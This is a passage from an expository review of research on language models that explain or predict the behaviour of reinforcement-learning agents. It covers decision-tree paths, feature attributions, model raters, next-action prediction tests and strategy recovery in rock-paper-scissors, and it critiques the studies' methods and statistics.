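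One of the published paths has 32 tests, and 29 of them are negative, such as "engineer is not in room (3, 2)". A test near the end shows that room (2, 2) contains rubble. The engineer moves east to room (1, 2), and the worked answer is that it is probably heading for that rubble. The path contains no goals, so the language model has to infer one.

The team compared paths with two alternatives. The first replaced the path with a few steps sampled at random from the agent's behaviour. The earliest version of the study, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), used five steps. The second alternative gave the model only the current observation and action. An expert graded explanations by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The table shows how often the explanations identified the right strategy. Each Search and Rescue figure is based on 20 explanations.

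| Agent and situation | Decision path | Sampled steps | Observation and action only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rescue, reaches its goal next step | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Rescue, goal further away | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescue, ambiguous | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, reaches its goal next step | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Search, goal further away | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Search, ambiguous | 90% | 0% | 0% |
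| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

In the ambiguous states, a Search agent and a Rescue agent would take the same action now but different actions next. The current observation alone can't distinguish them, so a random guess would be right half the time, and 20 random guesses would all be wrong about once in a million tries. GPT-4's scores of zero therefore reflect a consistent assumption that an agent in a rescue game goes straight for the rescue. The same assumption probably accounts for much of its 70% on ambiguous Rescue states, where the assumption happened to be correct.

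The zero for sampled steps is harder to interpret. GPT-4 received the sampled steps as arrays of ones and zeros but the paths as sentences. Of the three prompts for this game, only the path prompt included a reminder that the agent might not be acting optimally. The sample also had only five steps, whereas SySLLM put 50 episodes in its buffer. The comparison shows that a path works better than a tiny sample in an awkward format, and a current model given hundreds of readable steps might do much better.

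The path also contains much of the information GPT-4 needs to identify the strategy. A Search agent's path consists largely of tests for whether rooms have been explored, and a Rescue agent's path consists largely of tests for rubble. The tree, fitted to many episodes, has already separated the two strategies, leaving GPT-4 to name the difference. The worked examples, one from each of the three strategies, also gave GPT-4 the candidate names.

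GPT-4 was much worse at naming the room a Search agent was heading for. When given a path, it named the right room in 25% of the cases with a distant goal and 35% of the ambiguous cases. When the goal was one step away, it was right more often with sampled steps (95%) than with a path (70%).

### When the tree does not match the agent

The system explains an action only if the tree outputs the same action. The trees matched between 83% and 96% of the actions of the Search and Rescue agents and all of the Fixed agents' actions. They matched 78% in a version of Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, a set of gridworld tasks built on MiniGrid. A quarter of the BabyAI agent's decisions would therefore get no explanation. Simple rules fail to capture these decisions, and a user may most want to understand them.

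A tree that picks the same actions as the agent does not necessarily pick them for the same reasons. The BabyAI agent can only turn left, turn right or move forward, so a tree with the wrong rule will often match the agent's action by chance. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote only that the path shows rules the agent "may" have used.

A sample conversation in that version shows how a reader could forget this caution. The user asks why the medic ignored a victim in room (2, 2). GPT-4 answers that either the observation missed the victim or the medic did not consider it, because the victim does not appear in the decision path. But a tree can omit a feature because an earlier test carries the same information. If an earlier test already shows that the medic's route leads elsewhere, the tree does not need a test for the victim, whether or not the agent's network uses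 that input.

### Invented details and the people who read them

Zhang and colleagues also counted hallucinations, meaning false facts and unfounded reasoning. Explanations based on paths had far fewer than the alternatives. Giving GPT-4 sampled steps sometimes led to more hallucinations than giving it no behavioural information, because it made more cautious claims when it had none. A low count can therefore be a sign of vagueness, and means little without an accuracy score.

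Readers seemed not to mind the errors. For *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), Zhang, Guo and colleagues had 40 people make 1,106 choices between pairs of explanations. Half of the explanations based on sampled steps contained a hallucination, but hallucinations did not significantly affect which explanation people preferred. In interviews for the 2025 version, some participants admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, reasoning that it could be true of some other agent.

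People's preferences differed between the two studies. In the 40-person study, people preferred path explanations to those from sampled steps, and did not prefer a human expert's explanations to the path ones. In the 2025 study, with 29 participants, the preference for path explanations over those from sampled steps was no longer significant, and people clearly preferred the expert's explanations to the path ones.

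In a better test from the 2025 study, participants predicted the agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. Their predictions improved significantly more with path explanations than with sampled steps or a mechanical translation of the path, and results with path explanations did not differ significantly from results with the expert's explanations. The size of each advantage is unclear because the main text and the appendix list the same odds ratios (4.0, 14.2 and 18.1) for different comparisons.

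Zhang and colleagues' data are too limited to support their conclusion that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. Participants' suspicions had an odds ratio of 1.62 with actual hallucinations, where 1 would mean no relation. The reported standard error gives a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 10, so people might be very bad at spotting hallucinations or quite good at it.

### Giving the model the inputs that mattered

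Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning*, worked with trained agents in Lunar Lander and CartPole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Their prompt includes feature attributions, numbers that estimate how much each part of the observation contributed to the decision. They computed them with integrated gradients:

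$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

$F$ is the network's score for the chosen action, $x$ is the current observation, and $x'$ is a baseline such as all zeros. The method moves gradually from the baseline to the observation and adds up each input's share of the change in the score. Suppose the score for firing the left engine were 3 × tilt + 2 × rotation speed. With a tilt of 0.2, a rotation speed of 0.1 and a baseline of zero, the attributions would be 0.6 for tilt and 0.2 for rotation speed. Computing them requires access to the network, so trajectories alone are not enough.

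The prompt also explains what each engine does, warns of common mistakes and asks the model to reason step by step. Human raters gave each explanation two scores from 0 to 2:

- **Soundness** is high if the explanation gets the physics right and connects the action to the agent's objective.
- **Fidelity** is high if the explanation names the inputs with the largest attributions. An explanation with a soundness of 0 automatically gets 0 here too, which is one reason the two scores are nearly identical in most of the results.

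Fidelity here measures how well an explanation agrees with a list of attributions that the model has just read. The test would be harder if only the raters had the attributions.

The soundness score has a different problem because it assumes that the action helps. As one example of an explanation that deserves 0, the team gives "The agent pushes left to move away from the pad", because it contradicts the goal. But that sentence could be true of a badly trained lander. Such a rule would also make it impossible to correctly describe Langosco and colleagues' mouse, which ran past the cheese to the corner.

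### Reasoning errors, search and fine-tuning

The team tested seven language models on 15 states per environment. These are the average soundness scores in Lunar Lander, the harder of the two:

| Model | Step-by-step prompt | With search | Fine-tuned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.39 | 1.57 | – |
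| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

With the step-by-step prompt alone, most models made frequent mistakes. A typical mistake was getting a direction wrong, such as writing that the left engine corrects a tilt it actually makes worse. GPT-4o scored 1.78 in CartPole, which has two actions and four input numbers, but 1.05 in Lunar Lander, which has four actions and eight input numbers.

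The search method adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which is best known from game-playing programs. A language model writes an explanation, criticises it, rewrites it and scores the result for soundness, fidelity and fluency. The search then selects which version to improve next, and finally returns the one with the best score. With four rounds of four calls each, one explanation takes 16 calls. For larger models, Belouadah and colleagues report average gains of 23% in soundness and 17% in fidelity, though the gains were uneven, as the table shows.

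The search depends on whether the model can recognise a good explanation. Soundness rose from 1.22 to 1.90 when DeepSeek R1 did the scoring for Llama 70B, but only to 1.27 when R1 wrote the criticism. However, R1's own explanations reached 1.93 without any search, so a user with R1 could simply ask it for the explanation.

The smaller models were fine-tuned on 500 explanations per environment, which o1-preview wrote and people checked. The reported gains were 58% in soundness and 52% in fidelity. The published tests do not include a lander that flies in a different style, so the tuned models may have learned to explain ordinary landings more than to interpret an unfamiliar agent's behavior.

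These results count against zero-shot explanation with models like GPT-4o, which needed either many extra calls or hundreds of checked examples. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, needed neither. They date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's models are much stronger, so confusing left with right is probably no longer the main obstacle. The remaining difficulty is that a user has to supply the physics, the warnings and the attributions. A perfect score shows that a model can turn correct reasons into a correct sentence, which is much easier than finding those reasons in a set of trajectories. Lunar Lander is also famous, and the team did not disguise it, although later work on explaining failures did.

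### Language models as raters

Rating explanations by hand is slow, so Belouadah and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 to score them and took a majority vote. They measured agreement with the human scores using weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{4}$$

$O_{ij}$ is how often the humans gave score $i$ and the models gave score $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often this would happen by chance. A disagreement between 0 and 2 counts four times as much as one between neighbouring scores. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

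The abstract gives a kappa of 0.77 and a Spearman correlation of 0.88, which measures whether humans and models rank the tested systems in the same order. The detailed results are lower, with a kappa of 0.627 and a correlation of 0.824 for soundness, and a kappa of 0.611 and a correlation of 0.765 for fidelity.

The models' soundness scores exactly matched the humans' for 76.3% of the 198 explanations. This is little better than always answering 2, which would have matched 74.7%, because the humans gave 148 explanations a 2. The models identified 25 of the 38 explanations that the humans scored 0, all of which would be missed by always answering 2, but only one of the 12 that the humans scored 1.

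The team then inserted typical mistakes into correct explanations and added these to the set, bringing the number of unsound explanations to 95. The models caught 76 of them. If their verdicts on the original 38 stayed the same, they caught 51 of the 57 with inserted errors (89%) but only 66% of those with natural errors. Raters that pass a test with inserted errors may therefore do worse on natural ones.

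Some disagreements came from wording. The model raters treated "corrects its right tilt" as the opposite of "counteracts the right tilt", though this largely stopped when the rater and the model that wrote the explanation belonged to the same family. The raters also gave full marks to fluent explanations that were partly right and vague about the rest. Such errors may matter little when averaged over many explanations, so model raters are useful for comparing systems but much less useful for deciding whether to believe a particular explanation.

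These raters also had an answer key, which doesn't exist for a trained agent whose strategy nobody knows. Their prompt contained the attributions and the effects of the action, and when Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rank explanations, they gave it the correct explanation for reference.

Gross and Spieker (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, use exact calculation instead of raters. Their software works through every state of a small environment and computes, for example, the highest possible probability of reaching the goal after each action. They ask language models which action is best or which of two states is safer. Averaged over seven environments, Qwen3.5 scored 0.85, Gemma 4 31B 0.70, random answers 0.51, and the small Gemma 3 1B 0.43.

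The answers can be graded reliably, but the questions test knowledge of the environment and the best way to act in it, not of the agent's actual reasons. Gross and Spieker argue that a model which fails such questions cannot faithfully explain any policy. That seems too strong, because a model can correctly report that an agent always walks towards the nearest rubble without knowing whether this is a good idea. Knowing the best action could even encourage the mistake GPT-4 made with the Search agents.

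### From single decisions to a strategy

Plausible reasons for a single action are easy to find. When the engineer steps east from room (1, 0), it gets closer to 10 of the 20 rooms. If any of those rooms contains rubble or is unexplored, the explanation that the engineer is heading there will fit the action. A rater who knows only this step has little reason to rate that explanation as inaccurate.

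Explanations of single decisions can all be correct and still not reveal the agent's strategy. Suppose a Search engineer is correctly described as moving towards an unexplored room and, later in the episode, towards rubble. A Rescue engineer would also do both at some point. The agents differ in which goal they put first when both are available, and this is clearest when the Search engineer walks past rubble without stopping. Readers can't work out an agent's priorities from the explanations unless each one mentions what the agent passed up.

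In Lunar Lander, the explanation "it fired the left engine to reduce its tilt" could be true both of a lander that descends slowly all the way and of one that drops fast and brakes at the last moment. Explanations of both agents could be rated fully accurate for every state without ever mentioning this difference. A sample of 15 states can also easily miss the rare situations where an agent does something unusual.

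A language model can predict an agent's actions correctly and still explain them wrongly. With sampled steps from the Fixed agents, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly 65% of the time but identified the strategy in only 5% of cases. It correctly reported that the agents mostly moved north and south, but explained the movement as an attempt to rescue people.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies language models that explain their own answers, proposes a stricter standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict behaviour on related inputs. The engineer would apply it by moving the rubble or marking a room as explored, then checking whether the explanation helps predict what the agent does. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) goes further and converts explanations into rules that can be used to act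 in the environment. Under either test, "it is heading for the rubble" has to hold in states that the describing model did not see when it wrote the explanation.

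## Predicting what the agent will do next

Someone who understands how an agent behaves should be able to predict what it will do next. To test this, the tester hides one action from the describing model, asks the model to predict it, and compares the prediction with what the agent did. The test needs no raters because the record already contains the answer. A predicted action is either right or wrong, whereas several reasons can fit the same action equally well, as with the engineer stepping east.

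Lu, Zhao and colleagues applied this test to reinforcement learning agents in *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025). They call predictability "a key component of understanding" but accept that understanding as a whole is hard to measure. The language models they tested predicted well in one easy task and poorly in harder ones. Even the good scores are hard to interpret, because a simple rule that involves no understanding of strategy might have matched them.

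### Five questions about one moment

Each prompt describes the environment, including the meaning of every number in the state, the possible actions, the reward and the equations of motion. It then gives the last $H$ steps of an episode, followed by a question:

$$\mathcal{E}_{t,H} = \{(s_i, a_i, r_i)\}_{i=t-H+1}^{t}, \qquad y \leftarrow \text{LLM}\big(\,\cdot \mid x_{\text{query}},\ \mathcal{E}_{t,H}\big)$$

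The agents in this study observe the full state $s$. $H$ is the history size, $x_{\text{query}}$ is the new information that comes with the question, and $y$ is the model's answer. There are five questions:

| Question | New information | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next action | $s_{t+1}$ | $a_{t+1}$ |
| Previous action | $s_{t+1}$ and $s_{t+2}$ | $a_{t+1}$, the action between them |
| Agreement with a given action | $s_{t+1}$ and a proposed action | Accept if the agent took it, otherwise reject |
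| Next state | $s_{t+1}$ and $a_{t+1}$ | $s_{t+2}$ |
| Previous state | $a_{t+1}$ and $s_{t+2}$ | $s_{t+1}$ |

When a question asks for a state, the model only has to answer whether each number goes up, goes down or stays the same.

In MountainCar, the state consists of the car's position, with the flag at 0.5, and its velocity, which is negative when the car rolls left. The actions are 0 (push left), 1 (do nothing) and 2 (push right), and every step costs a reward of −1. Here is a next-action query with a history size of two, put together from states quoted in the paper:

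| Step | Position | Velocity | Action | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | −0.40838 | 0.00174 | 0 | −1 |
| 26 | −0.40849 | −0.00010 | 0 | −1 |
| 27 | −0.4104 | −0.0019 | ? | |

The paper does not quote the actions at steps 25 and 26, but anyone can work them out from the equation of motion in the prompt. With position $x$, velocity $v$ and next velocity $v'$, it rearranges to

$$a = 1 + \frac{v' - v + 0.0025\cos(3x)}{0.001}$$

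At step 25, the velocity changes by −0.001847 and the cosine term is 0.000847. The fraction is therefore −1 and the action is 0, a push to the left.

The previous-action question is therefore an arithmetic exercise in MountainCar. Lu and colleagues count it as a test of understanding the agent, but a model that can do the arithmetic will answer correctly for any agent, including one that acts at random. The same equation gives the next state. Of the five questions, only the next-action and agreement questions depend on how this agent behaves.

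The prompt for the agreement question tells the model to evaluate the action critically and encourages it to look for flaws, but the automatic score checks only whether the agent took that action. If the agent blunders and the model objects, the model's answer is marked wrong even though it followed the prompt.

### Scores on seven tasks

The team tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Meta's open model, on about 2,000 queries from seven tasks. The tasks were MountainCar, Lunar Lander, Acrobot (swinging the tip of a two-link arm above a certain height), Pendulum (swinging a rod upright and balancing it), and three in which a robot arm lifts, pushes or slides an object. All the models reasoned step by step before answering.

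The paper gives these average accuracies for three of the models, with prompts that number the steps of the history:

| Environment | Question | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MountainCar | Next action | 81% | 69% | 87% |
| MountainCar | Previous action | 80% | 74% | 77% |
| MountainCar | Next state | 37% | 34% | 41% |
| MountainCar | Previous state | 32% | 22% | 35% |
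| Acrobot | Next action | 46% | 45% | 65% |
| Acrobot | Previous action | 45% | 42% | 55% |
| Acrobot | Next state | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Acrobot | Previous state | 0.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% |

MountainCar and Acrobot each have three actions, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Lu and colleagues highlight accuracy above 75% in MountainCar, which the two larger models in the table achieved. Accuracy was lower in Acrobot, and no model did well at predicting the robot arm's actions, which each consist of four continuous numbers.

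The state scores drop partly because an answer counts only if every number in the state is right. Guessing "up" or "down" at random for each number would score 25% in MountainCar, which has two numbers, and 1.6% in Acrobot, which has six. Still, 41% is a poor result for something the models could have calculated from the prompt.

The format of the question also had a large effect on accuracy. In Pendulum, the action is a continuous torque, and the team divided its range into ten bins. Llama 3 8B was right at most 10.87% of the time when asked which bin the next action would fall into, but reached 47.73% when asked for the torque itself, which the team's program then put into a bin. With the same change, GPT-3.5 rose from 39.19% to 56.82%. Since the agent and the scoring bins were the same in both cases, a low score on this test may reflect a model's trouble with bins more than a poor understanding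 of the agent.

Lu and colleagues suggest that general knowledge about cars and hills helped in MountainCar. When they removed the task description from the MountainCar and Acrobot prompts but left the numbers unchanged, most scores fell considerably. They take this as a promising sign that language models can use more than numbers. The drop also suggests that much of the accuracy came from knowing the task rather than from the agent's record.

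### Why more history did not help

Action predictions generally improved with the first few steps of history, then levelled off or got worse as more steps were added. Across four of the questions, GPT-3.5 did best with three steps of history in MountainCar and five in Acrobot, Pendulum and Lunar Lander. GPT-4o always did best with two or fewer. Llama 3 70B did best in Acrobot with no history, only the task description and the current state.

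The SySLLM study lacked a control in which the model received no history of the agent's behavior. On Acrobot, Llama 3 70B scored well above chance, but adding records of what the agent did gave it no overall benefit. Above-chance accuracy therefore does not by itself show that a model is using those records.

The team concludes that the models struggled with too much data. That may be right for models of that generation, but such a short record also reveals little strategy. Five steps from one episode might show a car rolling left and little else, whereas SySLLM's buffer held 50 whole episodes. Lu and colleagues leave open whether thousands of trajectories would help.

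### What a rule that repeats the last action would score

One step of history is enough for a very simple predictor, which assumes that the agent will do again whatever it just did. If an episode has $L$ steps and the agent changes its action $k$ times, this rule's accuracy is

$$1 - \frac{k}{L-1}$$

In an invented MountainCar episode of 120 steps, the agent pushes right for 20 steps, left for 40, and right for the last 60. A rule that always predicts the agent will repeat its previous action makes 119 predictions and is wrong only at steps 21 and 61. It scores 98.3%, though it uses no information about hills, momentum or the flag.

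Suppose a describing model predicts that the car will rock back and forth, but predicts each turn one step too early. It is wrong at steps 20 and 60 and right everywhere else, so it also scores 98.3%. However, it is right at both steps where the agent changes direction, while the rule is wrong at both. Accuracy at those two steps alone would not be enough either, since a model that always predicts a change would get both right. A useful report would give accuracy separately for steps where the action changes and steps where it stays the same.

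Researchers in imitation learning, where a network learns to reproduce an expert's actions, call the tendency to repeat the previous action the copycat problem. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) describe an expert driver who brakes at a red light until it turns green and then accelerates. Repeating the previous action predicts every step but one, yet a car that drove this way would never set off. The team found the same tendency in networks trained to control six simulated robots, and some of the simulated cheetahs never started to run. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) notes that a copycat has low error on both training and validation data and fails only when it has to act.

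Lu and colleagues compare their models with random guessing but not with this rule, although the comparison would need only the recorded actions. This is a serious gap, because without the comparison readers can't tell whether 87% in MountainCar is a good score. The rule would also score 87% if the agent changed its action about 15 times in 120 steps, and it would beat every model in the table if the agent changed its action less often.

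The evidence on whether the models were copying is mixed. Copying would explain why the first few steps of history helped and later ones did not. But GPT-3.5 was not copying near the end of MountainCar episodes, because it kept making mistakes there even though the agent pushed right at every step and copying would have given the correct answer.

### Expecting the best behaviour

At those final steps GPT-3.5 predicted that the agent would push left, apparently to avoid overshooting the flag, and a longer history made almost no difference. Overshooting is harmless in MountainCar because the episode ends as soon as the car reaches the flag, but all three models in the team's most detailed review of the written reasoning treated it as a risk. They relied more on an assumption about how a sensible driver would behave than on a record of the agent doing the opposite.

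GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake with the Search agents. Lu and colleagues call it confirmation bias, starting from an assumption that the agent behaves optimally. The models predicted what they considered good behaviour instead of what the agent would do, and their idea of good behaviour was sometimes wrong. Braking before the flag, for example, is a mistake.

The team also looked for this bias by having a human reviewer judge whether the models' answers to the agreement question in MountainCar were reasonable, regardless of what the agent had done. A model that judged actions by what is best should score higher with the reviewer than with the automatic scoring.

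| Model | Correct according to the reviewer | Correct according to the agent's actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 81% |

The two strongest models did slightly better with the reviewer, as the team's explanation predicts. But GPT-4o's advantage was only two answers and Llama 3 70B's was one, based on 48 judgments, which fit the percentages better than the 50 steps the paper reports. The differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.45). This agent was also close to optimal, so its action rarely differed from the best one. The repeated errors near the flag are better evidence of the bias than this table.

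The prompt may also have made the model more likely to predict optimal actions, because it describes the agent as "optimally trained" for the task. The team tested prompts without the step numbers, the equations or the task description, but reports no test without this phrase.

Language models make similar assumptions about people, as Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. They used 9,831 problems in which people had chosen between two gambles, such as $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The second is worth more on average, but plenty of people would take the $40. People's choices had a correlation of 0.48 with choosing the gamble worth more on average. When GPT-4o predicted those choices using step-by-step reasoning, the correlation was 0.94, so its predictions were much too rational. Without the reasoning,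 the correlation was 0.28 and the predictions were further from what people chose.

GPT-4o's predictions came closer to the human choices when the prompt was about monkeys instead of people. So the assumption of rationality depends at least partly on how the prompt describes the decision-maker. This is a good reason to try Lu and colleagues' prompts without "optimally trained".

This problem may persist in stronger models. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked models and people to estimate the average outcome of 121 mostly new board games. Estimates from OpenAI's GPT-5 were closer to the outcome under perfect play than those from the earlier o3 ($R^2$ of 0.82 versus 0.71 on the 78 games where the team could calculate it), but further from people's estimates. Getting GPT-5 to imitate a novice was also harder than getting o3 to imitate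 an expert. This is only indirect evidence, because judging a whole game is different from predicting a particular player's moves. But it suggests that a model can become much better at working out the best move without becoming better at predicting when a player will make a bad one.

For trained agents the assumption is often reasonable, since training pushes them towards high reward. It fails when the agent has learned something unusual, as with the mouse that ran past the cheese. The MountainCar record above contains a small example. The textbook strategy is to push in whichever direction the car is already moving, but at step 25 the agent pushed left while the car was still rolling right. A model that predicted actions from the textbook strategy alone would get that step wrong and most of the others right.

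### Good predictions with poor explanations

Lu and colleagues' review of the written reasoning is the closest the study comes to a human evaluation of explanations. The reviewer counted six types of error over 50 steps of MountainCar. Llama 3 8B made 104 errors, Llama 3 70B made 42, GPT-3.5 made 29 and GPT-4o made nine. Some were basic. Llama 3 8B read the position −0.5729 as 0.5729, which puts the car past the flag, and GPT-3.5 described the agent as pushing right when its last three pushes had all been to the left. GPT-4o made no errors of this kind. Its nine errors came from misinterpreting the task or lacking knowledge of how much speed the car needs before it should turn.

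Llama 3 70B predicted the next action in MountainCar better than GPT-3.5 (87% versus 81%), but GPT-3.5 described the strategy better. GPT-3.5's descriptions often included the main idea, that the car has to go left to gain momentum for the hill on the right, while Llama 3 70B's rarely did. Choosing between the two by prediction score would therefore have meant using the model that was worse at describing the strategy.

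In physics, for comparison, Kepler could accurately predict the planets' motion from the shapes of their orbits without knowing the force that produces those shapes. Newton later found that force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict orbits, and it did so well even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces on the planets. The forces it predicted implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law changed depending on which solar systems the team used.

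*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) shows that the outcome depends on the design of the network. A network that received only a planet's last two positions developed something like Newton's account, while one that received a long history developed something like Kepler's. The paper concludes that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for having a model of the world. Both studies show that very accurate predictions can come from the wrong account of what produces the behaviour. But they used networks trained on orbits, so they do not show that a language model reading an agent's record has the same weakness.

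Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested a language model more directly in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, using short stories about a man called Jason. Jason wants fruit and can open a box beside him or walk about 50 steps to a basket. GPT-4o had to predict his choice from what he likes and what he believes is in each container. Its predictions agreed best with a rule that combines likes, beliefs and effort. Always answering "box" would match that rule 85% of the time, but the team also tested this baseline, and it fit GPT-4o's answers less well than the rule did.

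The team then turned the same choices into a story about a film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. Every situation with the fruit has an exact counterpart with the films, but GPT-4o's predictions in the two stories had a correlation of only 0.48. Some difference is reasonable, because waiting for a film is not quite the same as crossing a room. GPT-4o was also inconsistent within a story, because the likes and beliefs it inferred from an action often did not match those it had used to predict actions. A model like this could predict an agent's moves well but, when asked for the agent's goal, give one that would lead to different moves.

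A low prediction score can be misleading as well. If an agent chooses at random among three actions, an observer who understands it completely will still be right only a third of the time. In general, the highest accuracy that anyone can expect is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\max_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big]$$

which is the average probability of the agent's most likely action. For agents with some randomness, it is better to ask for probabilities and compare them with the policy's own, as Lu and colleagues propose for future work and as Wang and Liu (2025) do in *Observer, Not Player* for rock-paper-scissors players with known strategies.

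### Testing current models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Lu and colleagues' five questions with models from 2025 or 2026. The original scores are out of date because they come from models several generations old, which misread minus signs and had trouble with bins. A current model that can run code should answer the state questions in MountainCar almost perfectly, which would make those questions even less informative about the agent.

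Testing two agents that follow different strategies in the same environment would therefore be more useful than rerunning the old test. For example, one MountainCar agent might always push the way the car is moving, while another turns early. If they choose different actions in only 5% of states, a model that ignores the records and always predicts the textbook action would still score 95% on the agent that turns early, so the questions should come from the 5% where the agents differ. Swapping the two agents' records would then show whether the predictions depend on the records.

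The test should also involve a description. Lu and colleagues' models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but the accuracy scores counted only the answers, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the models could put the strategy into words. To check this, the describing model can write the strategy down, and a second model can make the predictions from that text alone. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) does something similar with programs instead of prose. If the second model predicts the early turns correctly, it must have learned about them from the text, because its general knowledge of MountainCar would have led it to expect the textbook push.

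## Recovering a strategy that the experimenter knows

When researchers write an agent's rules themselves, they can check whether a description is correct without asking experts. This is how Zhang and colleagues could tell that GPT-4 had misread their Search agents. Requiring the describing model to name a known rule also avoids a weakness of prediction tests, where a model may score well just by repeating the agent's last action.

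Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, used this design with rock-paper-scissors. All seven language model configurations they tested were worse, on average, at identifying players who react to recent moves than players who merely favour certain moves. A simple statistical method identified every player from the same records. Much of the models' difficulty seems to come from having to work through long lists of moves by hand.

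### Nineteen possible players

Each game has two scripted players. Sixteen of the possible strategies are statistical, which means they draw every move from fixed probabilities, regardless of earlier rounds. For example, one always plays rock, another plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly, and another plays each move a third of the time. Three more strategies are reactive (the paper calls them Markov players). All three start with a random move. After that, one plays the move that would beat the opponent's last move, one plays the move that would lose to it, and one copies it.

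The language model received a record of 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 rounds and had to name both players' strategies. For each length, there were 50 games between two statistical players and 100 between a statistical player and a reactive one. The prompt described all 19 possible strategies and included instructions to choose among them by looking for reactions to the opponent's previous move, then counting each player's moves. It included no worked examples.

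### Why counting moves is not enough

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player always plays the move that beats the opponent's last move, and the opponent plays at random. The opponent's three moves are equally likely, so the player's three responses are too, and the player's move counts look just like those of someone playing at random.

The order of the moves gives the rule away almost immediately. If the player follows the rule, each move after the first has probability 1. If it plays at random, each has probability 1/3. After ten moves that fit the rule, the odds in its favour are

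$$\frac{1^{10}}{(1/3)^{10}} = 3^{10} = 59{,}049 \text{ to } 1$$

Even the shortest records in the study had 99 such moves, which puts the odds at about 10⁴⁷ to 1.

Similar statistical players are much harder to tell apart. One of them plays rock, paper and scissors 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, and another 50%, 33.3% and 16.7%. If 100 rounds contain exactly 50 rocks, 25 papers and 25 scissors, the odds favour the 50-25-25 player by

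$$\left(\frac{0.25}{0.333}\right)^{25} \left(\frac{0.25}{0.167}\right)^{25} \approx 19 \text{ to } 1$$

An observer who used the evidence well would therefore find reactive players easier to identify. The language models found them harder.

Wang and colleagues' statistical method, maximum likelihood, does this calculation for every strategy on the list and picks the one that makes player $i$'s moves most probable:

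$$\hat{\pi}_i = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \log p_\pi\big(a^i_{1:T} \mid \tau_{1:T}\big)$$

Here $\Pi$ is the list of candidates, $a^i_{1:T}$ is the player's moves, and $\tau_{1:T}$ is the whole record. For a reactive candidate, a move that fits the rule gets probability $1-\epsilon$ and each of the other two gets $\epsilon/2$, for some small $\epsilon$. The method was right 100% of the time at every record length.

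That score is slightly higher than we would expect if the simulated players had drawn each move independently. When a record of the 50-25-25 player contains 50 rocks, the calculation favours the wrong player if 30 or more of the other 50 moves are paper. With independent draws, this happens about 10% of the time. The same is true of scissors, so even the best possible method should misidentify this player in about one short record in five. The simulated players probably matched their intended frequencies more closely than independent draws would.

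Some reactive players should also be impossible to identify. Against an opponent who always plays paper, a player who chooses the move that would have beaten the opponent's last one plays scissors in every round after the first. If its random first move was also scissors, its record is identical to that of a player who always plays scissors. But if the opponents came evenly from the list, this would affect only about one reactive player in 16, far too few to explain the language models' errors.

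### Longer records did not help

The gap between statistical and reactive players was statistically significant (p < 0.001) for six of the seven configurations: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, the small open model Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning (DeepSeek Reasoner) and without it (DeepSeek Chat). The gap was not significant for GPT-5 (p = 0.095), which Wang and colleagues ran at low reasoning effort.

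For four of the configurations, the paper gives the share of reactive players identified at each record length:

| Model | 100 rounds | 200 rounds | 500 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 84% | 70% | 80% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 82% | 88% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-5-mini | 58% | 52% | 34% | 40% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 42% | 48% | 44% | 14% |

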